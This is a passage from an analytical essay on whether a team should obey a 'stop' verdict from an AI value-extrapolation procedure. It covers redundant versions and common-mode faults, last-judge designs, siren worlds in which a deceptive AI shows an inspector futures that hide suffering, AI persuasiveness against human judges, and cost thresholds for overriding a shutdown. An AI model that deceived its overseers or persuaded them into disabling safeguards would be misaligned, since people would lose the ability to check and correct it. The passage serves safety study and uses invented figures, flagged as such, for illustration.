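Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no voting rule could have produced the right answer to those. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number. Still, the result suggests that a team could test its versions in pairs, find an acceptable rate of shared failure, and underestimate how often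 all of them would fail at once.

### What a second "stop" is worth

In the example with invented inputs, after a stop output had passed the consistency tests, the probability that people reject the system was 72%. Suppose another team builds a second version with the same error rates, so it returns "stop" 82% of the time if people reject the system and 2% of the time if they accept it. If the faults in the two versions are independent, a second "stop" is 41 times as likely when people reject the system as when they accept it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of rejection rise from about 2.5 to about 103, a probability of about 99%.

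Now suppose, with another invented figure, that the versions share 30% of their behaviour. This means that in 30% of cases the second version gives the same answer as the first, whatever the truth is, and in the other 70% it behaves independently. The chance that it repeats a "stop" is then:

- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.874 if people reject the system
- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314 if people accept it

The second "stop" is now less than three times as likely under rejection. The odds rise only to about 7, and the probability to about 87%. The next table changes the shared part and keeps the other invented inputs:

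| Behaviour that the versions share | Probability of rejection after a second "stop" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 72% |

If the two versions share even 10% of their faults, the remaining chance that people accept the system is more than five times what it would be with independent faults. If they share all their faults, the second version repeats every mistake of the first, so running it doesn't change the probability.

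The 30% figure may well be too low for a second program built from the same specification. The first "stop" has already passed consistency tests, which are good at catching crashes and empty results, so the false stops that remain are more likely to come from a bad definition. The second program would reproduce those false stops. At this stage, a team would probably learn more from writing a new specification than from building another program from the old one.

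It would be hard to measure how many mistakes the versions share. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A team with a value procedure could at least compare the versions on questions with known answers, such as short-distance wishes that living people confirm. That would give a rough lower limit on the shared mistakes, because the versions are likely to share more of them on questions that are hard for everyone.

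Disagreement would be easier to interpret if the question had one right answer. On the same invented inputs, a second version that returned "run" would reduce the probability of rejection from 72% to about 32%. Sharing more behaviour makes disagreement rarer, but the figure is the same whether the versions share 10% of their behaviour or 80%, because they can disagree only when they behave independently.

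### How many versions should it take to stop?

A team with several versions of the procedure has to decide how many must return "stop" before the system shuts down. Engineers face a similar decision with trip systems, which shut down a plant automatically when conditions seem dangerous. A trip system can shut down a safe plant or fail to shut down a dangerous one, and a rule that makes one of these mistakes rarer tends to make the other more common.

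With the invented error rates used above, each version returns a false stop in 2% of cases where people accept the system, and misses a genuine verdict in 18% of cases where people reject it. If either of two independent versions can stop the system, the false stop rate rises to 1 − 0.98² = 4.0%, and the rate of missed verdicts falls to 0.18² = 3.2%. The table also shows the rates if all the versions give the same answer in 30% of cases and are independent in the rest.

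| Rule for stopping | False stops, independent | Missed verdicts, independent | False stops, 30% shared | Missed verdicts, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version alone | 2% | 18% | 2% | 18% |
| Either of two | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 33% | 0.63% | 28% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 8.6% | 0.68% | 11% |

Requiring both versions to agree guards only against stopping by mistake. If the versions are independent, this rule would let the system run in a third of the cases where people reject it. The two-of-three rule produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single version, but requires building two more versions.

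Shared behaviour does the most harm to the rule that looked safest against false stops, which requires both versions to agree. Under this rule, it raises the rate of false stops from the 0.04% expected of independent versions to 0.63%, about sixteen times as high. A team that assumed independence would think it had almost eliminated false stops when it had reduced them by only about two thirds.

Knight and Leveson give examples of real systems that compare the results of two programs. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that help the aircraft fly slowly. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures.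 Other researchers had proposed pairs of programs for shutting down nuclear reactors.

The railway could let one program's objection stop the traffic because a red signal is safe, even if it makes trains late. A value procedure could likewise let one objection stop its final launch, since the programmers can still leave the machine off. After launch, people might depend on the system for medicine or food, in which case switching it off would no longer be safe.

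Knight and Leveson write that designers of critical hardware also look for common-cause faults, which could disable every copy of a part at once, and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. They mention an aircraft that crashed because a single pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

A team could do something similar for a value procedure by listing everything its versions share. The list might include the specification, the data about people's minds, the facts given to the extrapolated people, and any component downloaded from a public site. The team could then replace these one at a time and see whether the verdict changed. If both versions returned "stop" only while they used the same downloaded model of human preferences, that model would be the obvious place to look for a fault.

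### Disagreement without a mistake

When two programs written from the same specification disagree, the cause is usually a coding error, but it can also be that the specification has more than one reasonable reading. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification left open which of two methods a program should use to compare angles. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the two sometimes give different answers in borderline cases. The researchers counted a program as wrong if it differed from their reference program, although another reference program might have used the other method.

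The phrase "what people would want" leaves far more unspecified than a rule about angles. Suppose one specification gives people ten more years to reflect, another gives them fifty, and people would come to reject the system after about thirty. The first returns "run" and the second returns "stop", though both predict people correctly.

Engineers can often tell this case from a fault by making the specifications more alike. They could give the people in the first version fifty years to reflect as well. If it then returns "stop", the length of reflection explains the disagreement, and the engineers have to decide which length better captures what people would want. If it still returns "run", either some other difference in the definitions matters or one of the programs contains a mistake. The engineers can keep matching the specifications, one choice at a time, until the answers agree or the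 specifications are identical.

Yudkowsky suggested that the procedure might choose between definitions itself. It would survey the possible starting definitions and the final ones they lead to, then extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one was obviously best. This might settle some disagreements, but the competing definitions might also give different results for the philosophers.

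### Trying again until the answer changes

A team that builds a second version of the procedure as a check keeps both answers. But if it redesigns the procedure because it dislikes the first answer, it tends to discard that answer, which makes the next one much less trustworthy.

Yudkowsky meant his limit of about three tries for programmers who refuse to go ahead with what CEV would do. He suggested that they then try extrapolating an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. But each extra try gives the programmers more control over a future they are supposed to leave to humanity. He measured this control in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no choice. Choosing among three designs gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

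He calls it gerrymandering to search through acceptable designs for one that suits the programmers especially well, but he thinks it might be better to continue despite that accusation than to give up and let humanity perish. He also says that if the first attempt fails, the team should rethink its whole strategy before trying again, which rules out making a small adjustment and rerunning the procedure.

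The same limit makes sense for a team that refuses to accept a stop output, more because of the risk of error than because of power. Arbital's warning about hidden flaws after a dozen tries applies here too, and the page adds that needing that many tries would show that something was extremely wrong with how the team generates designs.

More reliable designs reduce the danger but don't remove it. Suppose that people reject the system and that each redesign wrongly returns "run" only 5% of the time, another invented figure, instead of the 18% used above. If the designs fail independently, the chance that at least one of them returns "run" is still 1 − 0.95³ = 14% within three tries and 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% within twelve. The chance rises because each extra try gives the team another opportunity to get the wrong answer it prefers.

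A team can avoid part of this error by counting all its results. This example uses the earlier invented rates of 2% for false stops and 18% for missed verdicts, starts from a 2% probability that people reject the system, and leaves out the consistency tests. If two independent designs return "stop" and a third returns "run", the probability of rejection is still about 86%. A team that counted only the third result would put it at about 0.4%.

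Sometimes a team is right to discard a result. If engineers find a reversed sign, correct it, and get "run", the original "stop" is no longer evidence that people reject the system. But they should be able to demonstrate the fault without pointing to the answer it produced. They could also ask whether they would have thrown away a "run" after the same discovery. If they would have accepted a "run" from a program that simulated people for only ten years, they can't reasonably reject a "stop" because ten years is too short.

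The team can more easily be strict about this if it decides, before anyone has seen an answer, how many designs it will try, what each one will change, and which random numbers it will use. Yudkowsky joked that he would choose the random numbers for CEV by rolling thirteen dice. Rolling dice would stop programmers from picking numbers that favoured the answer they wanted, provided they rolled only once.

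Arbital's design for a vote by the project's contributors includes a commitment of this sort, because the designers specify its one fallback in advance. The fallback extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the fallback also loses the vote, the team could still break the commitment by adding a third design, and it would be under the most pressure to do so if a rival project were close to launching its own system.

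## Can a last judge tell a verdict from a fault?

Tests and second versions give a team evidence about a stop output, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the machine. The people who built it are badly placed to decide, because they have spent years on it and may fear that a rival will launch first. They could leave the decision to somebody else, and the best-known proposal of this kind is the last judge, although its author meant it for a different decision.

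### One person and one bit

Yudkowsky imagined programmers who have finished a value procedure and want to look at the future it would create before launching it irrevocably. They might leave this to a last judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who returns only one bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop.

The judge needs to be tolerant because even a good future is bound to contain something that horrifies us. Yudkowsky compares us to Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether slavery should end if that would be a result. A judge who vetoed everything shocking would block moral progress as well as disasters.

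The judge is limited to one bit because Yudkowsky distinguishes refusing to take part from taking control. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In his view, programmers who tinker with a running CEV are taking over the world, while programmers who switch it off before the final launch leave humanity no worse off. A judge who could answer "yes, but bring back private property" would be taking control.

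A judge could still steer the outcome by repeatedly saying no, just as programmers gain control with each extra design they try. The judge would have even more control if the programmers knew the reasons for each refusal, because they could tailor the next design to the judge's taste.

Arbital suggests a drastic way to keep those reasons secret. The judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so the programmers would learn that the judge had refused but not why. But a judge with doubts about the future would then have to die to express them.

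### Looking at the answer

Arbital proposes these restrictions because builders who can look at the output can catch a disaster, but may also be tempted to replace everyone else's wishes with their own. The page illustrates the temptation with ancient Greeks who look and find that the output lacks the glorious deaths in battle they wanted. It also imagines more virtuous Greeks who refuse to look, and whose world is turned into paperclips by a flaw in their procedure that they never foresaw.

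Inspecting the procedure's inner workings might itself be dangerous. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that directly hack the mind of anyone who looks.

Bostrom discusses a similar check, which he calls "ratification", in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*. This design choice is whether people should review the AI's plans before it acts on them. An oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions, could describe what a second AI would do if people let it act on its own. This preview might prevent a catastrophe. The project's sponsors might also learn from it that they would get less than they had hoped, and become less willing to let CEV decide.

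The benefit seems much larger than the drawback, because a disappointed sponsor is a small problem compared with the end of humanity. A more serious problem is that the preview might leave out what the reviewers need to see, since an oracle can't describe every detail of a future and has to select some. If its model of what people value is wrong, it may fail to identify the details they would object to.

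### How a veto becomes a launch

All these proposals are for a judge who reviews a plan to go ahead. When the output is "stop", the only future to inspect is a world without the machine. The judge also has to work out what caused the output, whereas someone reviewing a launch can often decide whether the outcome is acceptable without knowing how the procedure arrived at it. Tolerance and broad-mindedness don't help much with finding the cause, and a good software engineer might do better.

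More importantly, a judge who can reject a stop output can start the machine. The table compares a judge who can only veto a launch with one who can also overrule a stop:

| Value procedure's output | Judge's opinion | Judge can only veto a launch | Judge can also overrule a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Run | Runs | Runs |
| Run | Stay off | Stays off | Stays off |
| Stop | Run | Stays off | Runs |
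| Stop | Stay off | Stays off | Stays off |

If the judge can only veto, the machine runs only when the judge and the procedure both approve. In the last column, the judge's opinion alone settles all four cases. The two columns differ in just one row, but in that row of the last column a single person can launch a machine that humanity may have rejected, which is the sort of power the one-bit design is meant to withhold.

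Yudkowsky's argument for off switches doesn't justify letting the judge overrule a stop output, because a refusal leaves humanity where it was, whereas a launch may be impossible to undo. The judge would also need a plan for the machine to carry out, and a stop output, unlike a recommended future, doesn't provide one. The programmers would have to supply it, perhaps by deleting the objection and running the procedure again, and that would involve much more than a yes-or-no decision.

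A team could give the judge less power than this, letting it only confirm a stop output. The machine would then stay off even if the judge disagreed. The disagreement would still go on record, which could matter to other projects deciding whether to treat the verdict as a reason to stop their own work. But the judge could not overturn a false stop of a good system.

If the judge can order more tests, a "no" sends the output back to the engineers while the machine stays off. They can then correct a false stop if they find and demonstrate a fault. To avoid retrying until some version returns "run" by mistake, the team should settle the list of extra tests before anyone sees the output. The judge's answer could still be a single bit, since a "no" would trigger the whole list.

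Ordering tests seems the best of the three powers. Overruling would make sense only if the judge were much better than the procedure at knowing what people want on reflection, and then the team could have asked the judge instead of the procedure.

### The AI as its own judge

Yudkowsky's general safety rule is roughly not to trust anything until you see that it "works better than you do". He applies this rule to an AI judging its own extrapolation of humanity, so before an irrevocable launch, the programmers should verify that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether an AI of this kind works sensibly. He expects the theory of friendly AI to determine what verification is enough and whether it has to include a last judge. He also warns that separately trustworthy parts may not be trustworthy together.

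The programmers could try to check this by planting faults. They might make a hundred copies of a simple value procedure, reverse a sign or fix the order of the arguments in half of them, and see whether the AI or a team of engineers finds more of the damaged copies. An AI that did much better than the engineers would have passed a reasonable version of Yudkowsky's test. But engineers can only plant faults they think of. If they believed that people mature best in isolation, they would put the padded-cell procedure among the undamaged copies and mark the AI down for objecting to it.

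The AI might also have no motive to report a fault in the procedure that gave it its goals. A separate AI might have more reason to report one, but Goel and colleagues found that language models give higher marks to models similar to themselves, so it might judge the first AI too generously if the two are similar.

### A human judge

Yudkowsky uses his example of infants who never become human to test anyone who wants to be the last judge. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads wise philosophical arguments for letting it happen, and must decide whether this is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky does not expect this scenario to happen, but admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers.

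His example assumes that nobody has arranged the future to impress the judge. A later AI safety thought experiment removes that assumption. In it, an evil AI can only choose possible futures and show them to a human inspector. If the inspector approves one, the AI must create it exactly as shown. A future is vast, so the inspector can check only a small part of it. The AI therefore looks for a future that passes every check and hides as much suffering as possible where the checks don't reach. Such a future is called a siren world.

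The argument doesn't depend on the evil AI. Siren worlds are possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a program that searched every possible future for the one that most impressed the inspector might find one by accident. Even if the winning future hid no suffering, it might not be good to live in, because the program would have chosen it for how well it impressed the inspector, and people can be happy without constantly showing it.

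The remedy is to search less. Siren worlds are probably rare, so an inspector who accepts the first satisfactory future is unlikely to come across one. An inspector could also consider only the futures that follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which would leave about 34 million (2²⁵) to choose from. Yudkowsky set similar limits when he considered letting a procedure look for a definition of "want" that gives coherent answers. He thought it should try only a few definitions and settle for an adequate one instead of the best, and that a last judge should check that the actual answer makes sense.

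A bare stop output gives a deceiver much less to work with, because it has no attractive details. But a deceiver could manipulate the reasons that come with it. A saboteur who had forged a verdict could generate a thousand explanations, test them on volunteers, and show the judge the most convincing one. Engineers could cause the same problem unintentionally by training the procedure to give explanations that people find satisfying. The judge would be safer with the first explanation the procedure gave, or with several that the team picked at random.

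### How easily an AI persuades people

A judge who doesn't understand an explanation will probably want to ask the AI about it, which gives the AI a chance to persuade him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models persuade people, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

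In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat unrelated to politics. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI models beat the debaters by 6.0 points here, and by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled the results of three experiments.

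Practice did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points. They drew level only with an AI that the researchers had limited to a person's length and speed, with about 55 words per message instead of 294 and a delay of about a minute and a half.

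Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Conditions with more claims per conversation also changed opinions more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

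The AI also persuaded people to donate more. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

A value procedure might not need a large model to write persuasive explanations. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Hackenburg, who also worked on that research, says in the article that developers can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive ones.

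However, persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

These participants were also quite unlike a last judge. They were paid volunteers with little reason to be suspicious, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A judge would know what was at stake and could take much longer. But the study gives little reason to think expertise would be enough protection, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. An AI that could extrapolate humanity would presumably also be far more persuasive than the models of 2026.

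The findings suggest some precautions. The AI could answer the judge's questions in short messages, with long pauses between them, while other people checked each factual claim. The judge could then wait several months after the last conversation before deciding. The delay would do little harm if the machine can safely stay off in the meantime, but much more if a rival were about to launch.

### An extrapolated judge

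If living people are too ignorant or too easy to persuade, the team could extrapolate the judge as well. Arbital proposes this because of a particular fear, that 90% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even on reflection. They might, for example, vote to allow people to own artificial minds as slaves. The project's contributors would want to prevent that, but if they inspected the result themselves, they would also be tempted to adjust it to their own taste. So an extrapolation of the contributors does the checking, in three stages:

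1. **First attempt.** The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check the result. If any extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI deletes the worry and extrapolates the person without it. It then extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and they vote for or against the result without being able to change it. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
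2. **Fallback.** If they refuse, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. It again deletes any strategic thoughts about passing the check. The contributors vote on this second result, and the AI carries it out if they approve.
3. **Fail.** If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely. People then rethink the project or follow a plan they agreed on beforehand.

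The AI also deletes some of the contributors' thoughts, so that they don't refuse the first result merely because they expect to like the fallback better or hope to build an improved system after a failure. Under Arbital's proposal, they should judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. There is some poetic justice in the fallback, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when the contributors do it to them.

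These stages work well enough as a veto on a bad future, but they can also let the contributors override a verdict to shut down, even though each vote is only a yes or a no. Suppose the first extrapolation finds that humanity wants the system to shut down. If the contributors approve, it shuts down. If they refuse, the AI moves on to the fallback, which might return "run", and the contributors could then approve that result.

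They would seldom have grounds to do this, because a shutdown usually leaves the world as it was, and that is not too horrible to allow. They might feel differently if they expected someone else to launch a much worse AI. A team could close this loophole by skipping the vote whenever the first result is a shutdown.

Deleting strategic motives could help with a stop output, since the extrapolated people might otherwise reject an acceptable system to get a better one. But bargaining is hard to separate from a sincere objection, because a person who thinks humanity should wait for a safer machine is also comparing this system with a later one. If the AI deleted that thought, it could turn an honest "no" into a "yes".

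In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg describes a stranger way for an extrapolated judge to fail. A team tries to extrapolate a man called Steve and gives the resulting mind control of an AI's off switch. Their method rests on a false assumption about what a human mind is, so the result has much in common with Steve's brain but isn't Steve. The mind is clever enough to understand this, and knowing that it doesn't come from a human makes it deeply uncomfortable about interfering with anything humans have started. It therefore approves any launch they propose.

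The judge would approve even an AI that wanted to hurt Steve as much as possible. It knows that the AI's goal rests on a misunderstanding, but it doesn't see this as a warning sign because every goal that ordinary people design rests on one. The real Steve can't help, because he never noticed the problem. If the team asked the judge about a stop output, its answer wouldn't depend on whether people reject the system. It might confirm the output because humans built the procedure, or overrule it because humans wanted to launch.

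An extrapolated judge could also fail by sharing the procedure's mistaken assumption, as Cederborg warns. Suppose the team behind the padded-cell procedure extrapolates one of its contributors as the judge. After the same simulated isolation, the contributor would probably share the objection and confirm the false stop.

Cederborg thinks such a judge might well catch a failure of implementation, and he does not conclude that teams should do without one. He compares the judge to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but would be extremely dangerous for a driver who thought it prevented all harm. A team might launch a system only because it trusted the judge, or switch off a judge that kept refusing.

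### What the judge's answer is worth

A judge's answer is evidence only if it depends on whether the verdict is genuine. In Bayes' rule, the odds that people reject the system change like this when the judge confirms a stop output:

new odds = old odds × P(confirm | reject) / P(confirm | accept)

If the judge confirms genuine verdicts and false stops equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is true of a judge who confirms everything, and also of one who thinks hard about each case but responds only to how well the AI argues.

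The example with invented inputs had reached a probability of about 87%. By then the stop output had passed the consistency tests, and a second version that shared 30% of its behaviour with the first had also returned "stop". Of the 10,000 imaginary projects, about 147 get this far. People really reject the system in 129 of them and accept it in the other 18. The next table adds a judge, again with invented figures, and assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the earlier ones:

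| Genuine verdicts the judge confirms | False stops the judge confirms | Probability of rejection if the judge confirms | Probability of rejection if the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 90% | 60% | 91% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 98% | 44% |

The last column gives a reason not to let the judge overrule a stop. When the judge in the bottom row disagrees with a stop output, there is still a 44% chance that people reject the system. So many of the remaining stops are genuine that the few this judge wrongly doubts are nearly as numerous as the false ones it rightly doubts.

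The judge in the third row confirms 90% of genuine verdicts and 30% of false stops, and so disagrees with about 26 of the 147 stop outputs. About 13 of those 26 are genuine. If the judge can only confirm, all 26 machines stay off, including about 13 that people would have accepted. A judge who can overrule lets all 26 run, about 13 of them against people's wishes.

Now suppose that the judge can order more tests, and the team builds a third version from a new specification. Suppose also, optimistically, that its faults are independent of all the earlier ones and that it has the same invented error rates. It would return "run" for nearly all of the 13 false stops and for about 2 of the 13 genuine verdicts. A team that launched whenever this happened would recover almost as many good systems as a judge who could overrule, and would override about 2 genuine verdicts instead of 13. Whether overriding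 those 2 is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to run a machine that people reject than to lose one that they want.

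## Which error costs more?

With the invented inputs, recovering about 13 good systems means overriding about 2 genuine verdicts. If running a machine that people reject is 20 times as bad as losing one they want, this trade-off is not worthwhile, because the 2 mistakes do as much harm as losing 40 good systems. If losing a good system is the worse mistake, the trade-off is clearly worthwhile.

### A threshold for obeying

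People either reject the system or accept it, and the team either obeys the stop output or overrides it, so there are four outcomes:

| | People reject the system | People accept the system |
|---|---|---|
| Team obeys | The system stays off, as people want (cost 0) | People lose a system they want (cost A) |
| Team overrides | The system runs against people's wishes (cost R) | The system runs, as people want (cost 0) |

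A is how much worse it is to obey a false stop than to run the system. R is how much worse it is to override a genuine verdict than to stop. Let p be the probability that people reject the system. Obeying is a mistake only if people accept it, so the expected cost of obeying is (1 − p) × A. The expected cost of overriding is p × R. Obeying is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

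p > A / (A + R)

The threshold for obeying the output depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. It is 50% when they are equally bad, so a team that obeys whenever the output is probably right is assuming that they are.

Suppose that a false stop only delays a relaunch, and that A = 1 and R = 20, which are also invented values. The threshold for obeying is then a 1/21, or about 5%, probability of rejection. On the earlier invented inputs, the stop output alone gave a probability of 46%, so the team should obey without waiting for more evidence. If the output then fails the consistency tests, the probability falls to 11%, and the team should still obey. An engineer who had started with a 0.1% probability of rejection would have reached only 4%, and would narrowly favour overriding.

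Now suppose that if the team stops, a rival with a more dangerous machine will take its place. A false stop is then much worse. Overriding a genuine verdict may be less bad, because stopping prevents less harm if the rival launches anyway. With invented values of A = 40 and R = 10, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%. The bare output falls far short of this, and an output that has passed the consistency tests is still below it, at 72%. If a second version that shares 30% of its behaviour with the first also returns "stop", the probability reaches 87% and the team should obey.

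The 72% case is uncomfortable because the team would be launching a machine that it thinks people probably reject. The rule still favours launching, since the expected loss is 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 from overriding the verdict and 0.28 × 40 = 11.2 from obeying it.

### What a team gives up by saying no

Yudkowsky argued that a refusal before the final launch leaves humanity no worse off. If so, a false stop might seem to do almost no harm, and nearly every stop output would be worth obeying.

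But Yudkowsky compares a refusal with the world before the machine, whereas A compares it with the world the machine would have made. If a doctor withholds a cure, the patient is no worse off than before but has still lost a great deal. In the same paper, Yudkowsky also warns that without the machine, Earth is on course to "vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", because somebody careless will build an AI first. His claim about refusal is a good reason to let programmers refuse to take part, but it doesn't show that refusing does little harm.

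A better argument for obeying is that a wrong launch may be permanent. A team that stops by mistake can find the fault and launch later, but after a wrong launch there may be nobody left who can stop the machine. Overriding a stop output makes this more likely, because the team can launch only by removing or ignoring whatever part of the procedure produced it. The machine then starts with that safeguard disabled. If the verdict was genuine, the team has built a machine that disregards people's objection to it.

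Even so, R can't be unlimited for anyone who wants to build such a machine. With the invented inputs used earlier, a "run" output still leaves about a 0.4% chance that people reject the system. If R were more than about 270 times A, the rule would forbid a launch even after a "run" output.

False stops can become permanent too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban, or work might move to less scrupulous developers. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

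These dangers might be greater for a shutdown verdict than for an ordinary moratorium. People might treat a verdict from humanity's wiser selves as final, so a false one could be harder to reverse. And if engineers showed that a bug had caused it, the public might dismiss the next verdict without examining it.

### Deaths and losses during a delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom made one of the best-known arguments about the harm of delay. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay prevents lives worth living. On plausible assumptions, this loss is extremely large. Yet he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should maximise the safety of technological development, not its speed.

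Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a civilisation would last a billion years. A one-year delay would lose about a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point would be as bad as a delay of 10 million years. On this view, a false stop that ends in a relaunch is a very small loss compared with an irreversible disaster.

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives much more weight to delay, because it counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks that a superintelligent AI could prevent many such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without the AI and about 1,400 with it, unless launching it kills everyone at once. If x is the probability that it does, a launch raises life expectancy when:

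(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold rule gives the same figure. Each person loses 1,360 years of expected life if a good system is never launched and 40 if a launch is fatal, and 1,360 / (1,360 + 40) is about 97%. A team that adopted these figures would need to be almost certain that a stop output was right before obeying it.

However, this model compares launching now with never launching. Suppose instead that the stop lasts one year and the team uses that year to make the machine safe. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people would die during the wait, so the delay shortens each person's expected life by about 34 years. A fatal launch shortens it by about 1,366 years, because it also takes away the long life that the safer machine would have provided. The threshold drops from 97% to 34 / (34 + 1,366), or about 2.4%. The same life expectancies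 can therefore support ignoring nearly every stop output or obeying nearly every one, depending on whether the team can launch later.

Bostrom's fuller models also allow for safety work, and in many of them the best choice is to pause after the system is built but before its wide release. Researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, after which waiting brings smaller benefits. For many of the risks and rates of progress he considers, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. A stop output before launch would come at this stage, so even an argument that emphasises the harm of delay can support a temporary stop.

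The errors would also harm some people more than others. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, who can wait for a safer one. If each person applied the threshold rule to their own interests, an 85-year-old would demand much stronger evidence than a 20-year-old before accepting a ten-year stop.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom warns in a preface to the paper's online post that he had set aside risk to humanity's long-term future, and that anyone choosing a date would have to consider other factors too.

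For a shutdown verdict, the main weakness of the 97% figure is that it concerns only death. People might reject a machine that would harm nobody, perhaps because they want to govern themselves, in which case R could be quite small. They might also reject one that would keep them alive in misery, and R would then be far more than 40 years of life. The objection given with a stop output could help a team tell these cases apart, if the team can show that the objection is the real reason for the output.

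### When another check is worth the wait

A team can also suspend the launch while it looks for more evidence. Whether waiting is better than deciding immediately depends on what the evidence could change.

Consider the team with the dangerous rival, whose stop output has just passed the consistency tests. With the invented costs of A = 40 and R = 10, overriding immediately has an expected cost of 7.2. Suppose the team waits for a second version instead, and will obey if it returns "stop" and override if it returns "run". On the earlier invented inputs, there is an 8.9% chance that people accept the system but the second version repeats the false stop. There is also a 9.0% chance that people reject it but the second version returns "run". The expected cost is:

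0.089 × 40 + 0.090 × 10 = 4.5

So the second version saves 2.7, provided that nothing goes wrong during the wait. The rival might launch in the meantime, which would leave the team in the same position as if it had obeyed, at an expected cost of 11.4 before rounding the 72%. If q is the chance of this, suspending is better than launching at once when:

(1 − q) × 4.5 + q × 11.4 < 7.2

This is true when q is below about 39%. If a team needed three years to build the second version, q might well be higher. If the team could run a cheaper test in a week, it should probably do so even in a close race.

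With the other invented costs, A = 1 and R = 20, the consistency tests would leave the probability of rejection at 72% after a pass or 11% after a failure. Both are above the 5% threshold, so the team would obey either way and has no reason to wait for the tests. If the machine can easily be relaunched, obeying amounts to suspending the launch, and the team can still run the tests while the machine is off. If the output failed them and the second version then returned "run", the probability of rejection would fall to about 2% on the invented inputs, assuming the two results are independent. The team could then launch, as long as it had fixed its list of checks in advance.

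Bostrom models something similar with safety tests. In his model, the finished system starts with one of seven risks of catastrophe, from 1% to 99%, and nobody knows which. Safety work gradually lowers the risk. Each time the risk falls by a fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a launch date beforehand. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

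### A careful team that disables its judge

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg describes how sensible people could get this decision disastrously wrong. A team builds an AI and gives an off switch to an extrapolated person, the last judge, who keeps switching the AI off. The team investigates and concludes that the judge is probably broken. This conclusion is reasonable given what they know, but it is false.

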